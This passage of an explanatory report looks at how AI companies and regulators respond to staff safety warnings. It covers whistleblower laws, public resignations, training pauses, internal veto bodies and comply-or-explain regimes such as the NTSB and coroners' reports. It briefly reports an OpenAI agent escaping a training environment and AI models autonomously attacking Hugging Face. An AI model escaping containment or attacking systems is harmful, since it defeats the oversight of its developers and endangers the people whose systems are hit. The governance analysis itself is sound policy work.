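Researchers can take their complaints to a regulator, which can demand documents and impose penalties, or to Congress, which can also demand documents. Meta's virtual-reality researchers went to Congress in 2025. But a company can refuse a good safety recommendation without breaking any law, so a regulator may have nothing to enforce. Investigations are also slow, and colleagues can often guess who made an anonymous report if only a few people knew the facts.

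California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects some of these employees. An AI developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or an internal investigator about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

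Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, they must update the person who made a report on the investigation and what they have done in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. If the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring had used such a channel, and their concern had met the law's threshold, the directors should have heard of it within three months. These provisions would not have required the directors to do what the employees asked.

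The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel for reports, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The EU's AI Act extends the directive's protections to people who report breaches of the Act. They may go directly to a regulator, and in some cases to the public, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

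US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would let workers who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay. Unlike SB 53, it would also protect workers who report that a company failed to respond properly to a serious danger short of a catastrophe, even if the company broke no law. This provision comes closest to protecting someone who reports a refused recommendation.

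| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a poor response to a substantial danger |
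| Where they can report it | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators | The company or a regulator | Regulators, Congress, supervisors |
| Whether they can go public | No | In limited cases | No |

SB 53 leaves large gaps. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so an employee who reported that a chatbot flattered vulnerable users would probably not be protected. The law also does not list evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may tell, so it would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, whatever he said. A researcher whose job is to make models more capable may have no protection at all.

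Older laws fill some of these gaps. California protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law. Federal law protects people at publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, which became relevant to Anthropic when it went public in November. Another federal law protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. None of these laws gives employees a general right to tell the public that a company has made a lawful but dangerous decision.

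### Resigning in public

Researchers can warn the public, as Jacob Coxon did. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

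Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

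The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The figure is a personal estimate, but his statement about the plan is stronger evidence because he leads that work and had nothing obvious to gain by saying it. He said this without resigning, which suggests that Anthropic gave its staff more freedom to criticise it in general terms than the law required.

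The reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI staff, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). Democrats led the calls for new rules, but some Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Coxon may have made that bill more urgent, but Thune had already told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

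Coxon also testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say at that hearing how large the risk was.

A public resignation can draw a lot of attention to a problem, but the person who resigns gives up a salary, colleagues and access to new information. It can also weaken dissent inside the company. If the most worried researchers leave, surveys and internal debates will show less concern, even though the technology is no safer. Jan Leike avoided some of these losses when he left OpenAI in 2024 by continuing his safety research at Anthropic. Coxon left the industry, which made it harder to accuse him of helping a rival, but he can no longer see what either company is doing.

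### The companies' steps of 30 November

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that the company also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. As an experiment, after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making later models more capable.

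A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that no one pass a limit without proof of adequate safeguards. As Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The only sacrifice they described was OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent had escaped from a training environment.

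Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that dangerous AI would arrive two to three days later, about 6% of the delay. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues while the training run waits, so Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a company can lose much of its lead over a rival without greatly changing when the whole industry reaches a dangerous level.

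The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to every new frontier model. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and that of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. But the length of the delay is a poor measure of how well Anthropic used the time. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how much harder the weights were to steal in January than in November.

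They would also need to know that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so it might protect an employee responsible for safety risks who exposed such a cover. The employee would have to report it to the attorney general or another recipient on the law's list, rather than post it on an internet forum.

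### Whether the petition caused them

Several other events took place in the four months between the petition and these announcements. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already slowing its development in August because of security and alignment concerns. In September, Coxon resigned and OpenAI's agent escaped. The Hugging Face attack came before the petition and could have encouraged both the signatories and the executives.

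The executives' own explanations don't settle whether the petition led to the delay. Amodei wrote in his September essay that two things had convinced him of the need to slow down, one of which was how fast AI had been advancing since roughly the summer. He gave security and alignment as the reasons for the November delay. He had also signed the petition, so his signature and the delay may both have followed from a view he already held. The petition was about government support for an international effort, so the companies didn't do quite what the signatories had asked. Amodei's proposals for legislation and OpenAI's for shared limits are closer to that request than the training delay is.

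The best evidence of the petition's influence is the term "pacing", which Wang coined and the petition popularised, according to Korbak and colleagues. Amodei then called both his essays *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The petition may also have made slowing down easier to defend to investors and staff, because so many people at rival companies had publicly said that the world might need to do it. John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, gave a similar reason for signing, and added that he wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

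Influence on the language is much less than causing the delay. Suppose Anthropic had a 70% chance of delaying its training without the petition and an 80% chance with it. If the petition could only have made a delay more likely, the chance that this delay depended on it is

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.7}{0.8} = 12.5\%.$$

If the chance of a delay without the petition had been only 20%, the answer would be 75%. Nobody outside Anthropic has a good estimate of that chance, so outsiders cannot show that the petition caused the delay. The petition certainly did not cause it alone. Dated records of the discussions before November could show whether anyone at Anthropic raised the petition as a reason, or whether the company had planned the delay before July.

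## Giving safety staff the power to stop a decision

Safety staff who petition, resign or write to a regulator after their company rejects a recommendation are trying to get somebody else to act. The company could instead give some safety staff the power to veto a launch, a test or a training run, even when executives want to go ahead. How effective the veto is depends on who holds it, who can appoint and remove them, what triggers it, who can overrule it and whether anyone else finds out when it is overruled.

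A cautious person with a veto will block too much, because the holder takes the blame for a disaster but gets little credit for a useful product that comes out on time. Keeping each stop short limits the harm from unnecessary ones. For example, any of a few named people could halt a launch for 72 hours, after which a committee would have to extend the stop in writing or let it lapse. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works a little like this for alerts from its monitoring software.

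### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the shuttle programme's managers were responsible for cost and schedule as well as safety. It recommended creating an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. The authority would be funded by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

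Under that design, a programme needs permission to fly with a part that fails a requirement, so it cannot fly the part if nobody replies. In 2018, Uber treated the lack of a reply as approval.

NASA adopted a version of the idea. Its technical authorities have funding separate from the projects they check, and they can take a disagreement up to the administrator, who makes the final decision. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal because they agreed that the crew could shelter there. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

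The safe return does not prove that Griffin was right. But the public knew before the launch that his two most senior advisers on the subject had objected, and he had to defend the decision under his own name. NASA had an easier job than an AI company in some ways, because it launched only a few shuttles a year and had no competitor about to launch first.

### OpenAI's two committees

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses how dangerous a model's abilities are and whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards, the group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision on every deployment, and can make it without the group's involvement. Members serve one-year terms, so the chief executive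 can replace a member who objects when their term ends.

The company documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. It also promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but the framework does not specifically require it to disclose when the chief executive has rejected the group's advice. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches that conclusion by analysing which actions the policy requires, which it only encourages and which it allows.

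The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the group. That may go too far, because somebody has to weigh a model's risks against its benefits, which can include helping defenders find security flaws. NASA's administrator also makes the final decision. Requiring OpenAI to publish each override would be a smaller change, and it would give the company's chief executive the same reason to be careful that Griffin had.

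The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, is more powerful. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on conditions:

- The nonprofit keeps control of the company and has the sole power to appoint its directors, according to Delaware News (2025).
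- The committee can stop the release of a new product, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. It can also require safety measures, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests, under the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).
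- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. This comes from WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the Not For Private Gain campaign called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, though it had urged the attorneys general to block the deal. But Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

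In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dispute, which was not about a particular launch, showed that a board can have the legal power to stop a chief executive and still lose if employees and investors take his side.

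The committee's independence is also incomplete. When the restructuring took effect, the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's board had the same members except for Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. As former OpenAI employee Page Hedley pointed out to Obsolete, the Foundation directors' power to dismiss the company's directors was therefore largely a power to dismiss themselves. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and to the committee. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the second separate director that Delaware required. Bret Taylor still chairs both boards. The Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so a halt that hurt the business would cost the Foundation money. The California agreement forbids directors from taking that into account, though a violation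 would be hard to prove.

The clearest power of OpenAI's committee is over releases. That power does not cover models kept for internal use, such as the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommended that AI companies set up one board to oversee decisions about the internal use of advanced models, and a separate team to monitor that use. OpenAI's committee may also "oversee and review" development, and could perhaps have intervened in the July tests if it had heard about the early signs in time.

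To hear about such things, it needs people whose job is to look for them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that same month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a model was safe enough. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. Under terms published in 2023, the trust would eventually elect a majority of the company's directors, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent.

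Electing directors is a slow way to influence a safety decision. The trustees can choose directors who might later overrule a chief executive, but this power does not let them stop a training run immediately.

The Future of Life Institute found it "unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership" at Google DeepMind. It recommended that the company name an executive risk officer and commission independent audits. Google DeepMind may have such a body but not have described it publicly. If its own researchers cannot identify that body either, they cannot appeal to it.

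| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive | Recommend | Chief executive, unless the board reverses him |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit's board | Stop a release, require safety measures | The nonprofit |
| Anthropic's trust (2023 terms) | Existing trustees | Elect company directors | A supermajority of shareholders |
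| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| NASA's technical authorities | NASA's leadership | Refuse waivers, record a "no-go" | Administrator |

### Whether OpenAI's framework stopped its training in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI appeared to show that a company's own rule could stop it, though the dates support only part of this account. OpenAI had decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, and that this was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the slowdown as required by the framework.

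A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says OpenAI made its decision about Astra the night before. The company paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. If that pause had ended by 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, before the decision about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*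 (2026) says the pause came after the attack on Hugging Face and was meant to make the training systems more secure. The attack therefore explains the two-week pause better than the rule does.

The rule may explain why OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which it restarted on 28 August after new safety and security requirements were in place. This is close to what the framework required, but some training of Astra continued throughout. The framework also does not specify how detailed the Critical safeguards must be or who confirms that they are good enough. On 1 September OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical and announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

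The halt may also have come too late. In July Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that on "a plain reading" the models that attacked Hugging Face had already reached the Critical level. His reason was that they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this. It later said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the level below Critical.

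In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became this dangerous. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

None of OpenAI's three posts names the person or committee that ordered the pauses. Altman publicly defended them, writing that "we always said we would take action" if abilities advanced faster than safety. The episode shows that OpenAI was willing to accept an expensive delay, and outsiders could check that delay against the framework, but it does not show that anyone could have imposed the delay on an unwilling chief executive.

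### Promises to pause that companies weakened

A few weeks before OpenAI's August pauses, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" promises to pause on their own if their models came close to danger limits. Some had made pausing conditional on what competitors did. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The best grade for a safety framework was Anthropic's B-.

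The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Their views are a good reason to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding about promises, because anyone can check that finding by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

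Anthropic's change drew particular criticism because its policy had once been the model for others. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it withdrew that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company faced competitive pressure and needed flexibility to remain viable. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the promise.

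The companies' later actions do not match their promises very well. OpenAI paused that summer although it was one of the four. Axios wrote that Anthropic said in August it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic then delayed a training run in November. Companies evidently sometimes pause without a firm promise, but a promise matters when a company would prefer to carry on.

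### Can a rule bind a company that is free to rewrite it?

Critics say that it cannot, because a company will simply change the rule when it becomes inconvenient. This is too strong, since changing a rule in public has a price. Suppose a pause would cost the company $S$ and bring it a benefit $B$, such as avoiding an accident it would have to pay for. With no rule, a company that looks only at its own interests pauses if $B > S$. If breaking or rewriting the rule would cost it $R$ in lost trust, it pauses if $B + R > S$. The rule therefore changes the decision only when

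$$B < S < B + R.$$

With $B$ at $100 million and $R$ at $200 million, the rule leads to a pause that costs $250 million, but if the pause would cost $1 billion, the company rewrites the rule. The critics are right about the most expensive pauses, which may well be the ones that matter most.

Kaplan's reply is that a rigid rule can do harm if rivals do not share it. Imagine a careful company and a careless one competing to build a dangerous kind of AI. If the careful company gets there first, the chance of a catastrophe is 4%, and if the careless one does, it is 10%. At present the careless company has a 30% chance of winning, so the overall risk is

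$$0.7 \times 4\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 5.8\%.$$

If a pause raises the careless company's chance of winning to 50% and achieves nothing else, the overall risk rises to 7%. But if the careful company uses the time to cut its own risk from 4% to 1%, the overall risk falls to 5.5%. In this example, the pause is worthwhile if it gets the careful company's risk below 1.6%. So the reply is a good objection to a pause in which the company only waits, but a much weaker one if the company uses the pause to reduce its own risk. The reply also depends on the company being right that it is the careful one, and its rivals probably believe the same about themselves.

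Competition is a reason to write an exception into the rule beforehand, as OpenAI did. Under its framework, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is weak if the other developer has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met all the conditions. Still, the exception leaves OpenAI much less leeway than the pauses that AI companies' leaders have said they would support. According to the Future of Life Institute, those pauses would begin only if several companies in several countries stopped at the same time, and the proposals do not define what would trigger or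 end a pause, or who would judge.

The procedure for changing a rule matters as much as the exceptions to it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework, but the chief executive, whom the rules are supposed to restrain, makes the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy from May 2026 written to meet Californian and EU law, is slightly stricter. It requires OpenAI to present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee for oversight and publish its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later.

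A company that wanted its rules to hold could tighten them immediately but require a 90-day wait and the committee's consent before loosening them. Models already in training would stay under the old rules. If a rival's release made the wait dangerous, the committee could shorten it and publish the reason. The company could still adapt to competitors, but it would find it much harder to loosen a rule to suit a model it was about to release. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general already provide some of this protection, because OpenAI made those promises to two states and must give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes.

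## Laws that require an answer, an audit or a published framework

A company can rewrite its own safety policy but not a law. Several institutions can already require organisations to respond to safety advice they might prefer to ignore. Most use a form of "comply or explain", which requires an organisation to adopt a recommendation or give its reasons for refusing. Their results suggest what a similar rule could achieve at a technology company.

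### Transport recommendations in the United States

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, derailments and other serious accidents. It cannot order anyone to change anything, but when it sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the reply to state whether the secretary intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. The secretary must include a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The NTSB publishes every recommendation and reply in a free database. Each year the secretary must also tell Congress which airline recommendations the department has refused or not yet finished, and explain any missed deadline.

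This duty binds only the secretary. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks all recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, but a private company can ignore the request. After the death in Tempe, the NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system for its self-driving tests, and this law did not oblige Uber to answer.

The NTSB also grades the replies. It can list a recommendation as "Open--Unacceptable Response" if the recipient acts too slowly, or disagrees and fails to persuade the board. According to NTSB's *Status Explanation*, this label means the board thinks the evidence is strong enough to ask the recipient to reconsider. The recommendation therefore stays open after a refusal, and the NTSB decides how to record the answer. OpenAI and METR had no such arrangement when they disagreed about how many of METR's recommendations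 OpenAI had adopted.

About four in five recommendations win acceptance. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. These figures are suspiciously steady. If the board made 300 recommendations a year and recipients accepted 82% of them on average, chance alone would typically move each year's rate by about

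$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{300}} \approx 2.2$$

percentage points. The published rate never moved by more than 0.4 points from one year to the next, so it is probably a running total. If so, it can't show whether recipients became more or less cooperative in any particular year.

An agency can also accept a recommendation without acting on it. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that agencies eventually adopt most of the NTSB's recommendations but never carry out many others, and that hundreds remain unresolved for years while agencies weigh the benefits against the cost. A deadline for answering does little to speed up the work when the agency answers that the matter needs more study. The NTSB called for automatic systems to prevent train collisions after a 1969 crash in Connecticut. Congress required them in 2008, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020.

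### English coroners and the death of Molly Russell

Coroners in England and Wales investigate deaths that were violent, unnatural or unexplained. If an investigation reveals a continuing risk to other people's lives and the coroner thinks someone should act, the coroner must report the risk to a person or organisation with the power to reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner allows longer. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) says the reply must either describe the action taken or planned, with a timetable, or explain why the recipient proposes none.

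Unlike the NTSB, coroners may not recommend a particular remedy. They identify the concern and leave the solution to the recipient. They do not assess whether the reply is adequate and cannot punish anyone for a poor or missing one, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2022). The Chief Coroner thinks this is right because "coroners are judges, not regulators", as quoted in Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026).

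Technology firms faced this procedure after the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who ended her life in 2017 after viewing suicide and self-harm content online. In October 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, wrote to Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the British government. His six concerns included age checks, recommendation algorithms, parents' ability to see what their children were viewing, and the lack of separate platforms for adults and children. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022) records replies from all five.

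Meta took 54 days to respond to the coroner's report. Its *Response to Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022) acknowledged that Meta had no separate platform for teenagers in the UK, then described features that made Instagram different for them. Meta wrote that it showed under-18s notifications suggesting they turn on one of these features, the Take a Break reminders, but it didn't say how many had done so. Low adoption figures later emerged in the Oakland trial, but the coroner had no power to ask for them. Meta also said it hoped to bring further tools to the UK "soon", although the rules call for a timetable.

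Twitter took 119 days to respond, after an extension. In its *Response to Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2023), the company argued against separate platforms for adults and children. It wrote that some teenagers will always discuss their mental health online, and that adults on a shared platform can support them, whereas other teenagers may not know how to respond. Twitter did not show that this happens often enough to outweigh the risks, but its argument was specific enough for critics to dispute. Most of the rest of its letter, like Meta's, described existing features.

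The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in Molly's memory, called the companies' replies "underwhelming and unsurprising". The family's lawyer welcomed Pinterest's commitment to third-party auditing, according to the foundation's *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report*. The response rate was 100%, a complete success by the usual measure. But when a report identifies a concern and no remedy, companies can easily answer it by listing whatever they already do.

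Many other coroners' reports get no answer, but counts of how many differ widely. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, an academic project, found that 1,495 reports (28%) had received no reply and another 741 only partial replies, according to Patient Safety Learning. The official figures are far lower. Coroners issued 713 reports in 2024, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, and the Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists only 25 from that year with overdue replies.

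The gap is partly due to the two sources counting different reports. The Tracker's percentages imply a total of about 5,300 reports, so they cover many years, while the Chief Coroner began publishing her list only at the end of 2024. She also includes a report only after the local coroner's office confirms that a reply is missing. Researchers who rely on published replies cannot tell whether an organisation never answered or its answer was never put online. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, for example, found that fewer than half of recipients had replied or had their replies published, so some of the rest may have replied too.

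The Chief Coroner hoped that a public "badge of dishonour" would prompt replies. She listed 25 overdue reports from 2024, then 12, nine and three for the next three periods of about six months. The decline is encouraging, but other changes could explain it, and according to Clyde & Co, 16 reports from 2024 still lacked at least one response when she published her latest annual report. Most of the organisations on the lists are public bodies, but the 2024 list includes the question-and-answer site Quora.

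### Criticism that stays private if an audit firm fixes the problem

American accounting regulation requires audit firms to fix problems rather than reply to criticism by letter. After the collapse of Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year. It publishes part of each inspection report but initially keeps its criticisms of a firm's system of quality control private. They stay private if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise, the PCAOB publishes them.

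The threat of publication is credible because an audit firm's business depends on its reputation. But publication can come well after the deadline for fixing the problems, because the PCAOB also needs time to judge the fixes. It first published criticisms of this kind about a Big Four firm in October 2011, from an inspection report on Deloitte dated May 2008.

The effect of inspections on audit quality is hard to measure. In 2024, inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits they examined, down from 46% in 2023. These rates are high after two decades of inspections, but inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, and nobody knows how bad the work would be without inspections. The public also cannot count the successes, because problems that firms fix in time stay secret.

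A company whose lawyers fear public admissions might accept this model more readily than immediate publication, and the private period would give it a reason to fix the problem. But the users at risk wouldn't know about the problem during those 12 months. That secrecy may be tolerable when the problem is weak testing procedures, but it is much harder to defend when strangers are sending sexual messages to 13-year-olds.

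### The Oversight Board's record at Meta

Meta voluntarily accepted a comply-or-explain rule when it created its Oversight Board, which selected its first cases in October 2020. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts and reply publicly within 60 days to its wider recommendations, which are not binding. Meta funds the board through a trust and cannot take back money it has already committed. No regulator enforces the arrangement, so if Meta gives a bad answer, the board can only criticise it.

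The board learned to write recommendations that were harder to evade. *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, describes an early case in which the board asked Meta to report on its overall enforcement of its rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. Meta instead promised to look for ways to communicate its work against Covid-19 misinformation. The board now asks for one change at a time and states what evidence would show that Meta had made it. It rates each reply on whether Meta addressed every part of the recommendation, committed to concrete action and gave a timeline. By December 2023, 53% of Meta's first replies had received only the middle rating because they lacked a timeline.

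The Oversight Board had made 317 recommendations to Meta by August 2025, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Published evidence showed that Meta had fully carried out 60 of them (19%) and partly carried out another 47. Meta was working on 89 more. It said that it had completed or was already doing a further 47, but had published nothing to prove this. It had declined 46, and had omitted or reframed 26.

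The board's headline figure is that 74% of its recommendations are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does", though those categories add up to 77%. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* restates this as Meta "has implemented 75%". The board's own evidence shows that Meta had implemented 34% at least in part. Meta had replied to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a still more generous figure, 80%, for the share it had committed to implementing or "exploring the feasibility of". The board has a reason to choose the flattering number too, because it has to justify its own existence, though outsiders tend to suspect the company of rounding up.

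Meta and the board can also disagree about when a recommendation is complete. The board asked Meta to make its Content Library, a research tool, a suitable replacement for the older CrowdTangle. The board would consider this done when a representative survey showed that at least 75% of users could reasonably continue their research, and it wanted the first results by early 2025. In an appendix covering the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation "Complete", citing improvements to the tool and continuing conversations with users but no survey. The board had also asked for proof that Meta was giving former CrowdTangle users access within three weeks. Meta refused on privacy grounds to share the list of those users, and marked this recommendation complete too. Meta could have published the waiting times without the users' names, which it may have had good reason to withhold.

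The board has had some influence on Meta. The company used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. After Meta relaxed the rule on the board's advice, the daily number of posts that contained the word and drew more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The board compared the months before and after the change, so events in the news could account for some of the increase. Meta also began labelling AI-generated content on the board's advice, but in September 2026 the board still called the company's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

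| System | Deadline | What counts as an answer | Penalty for not answering | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
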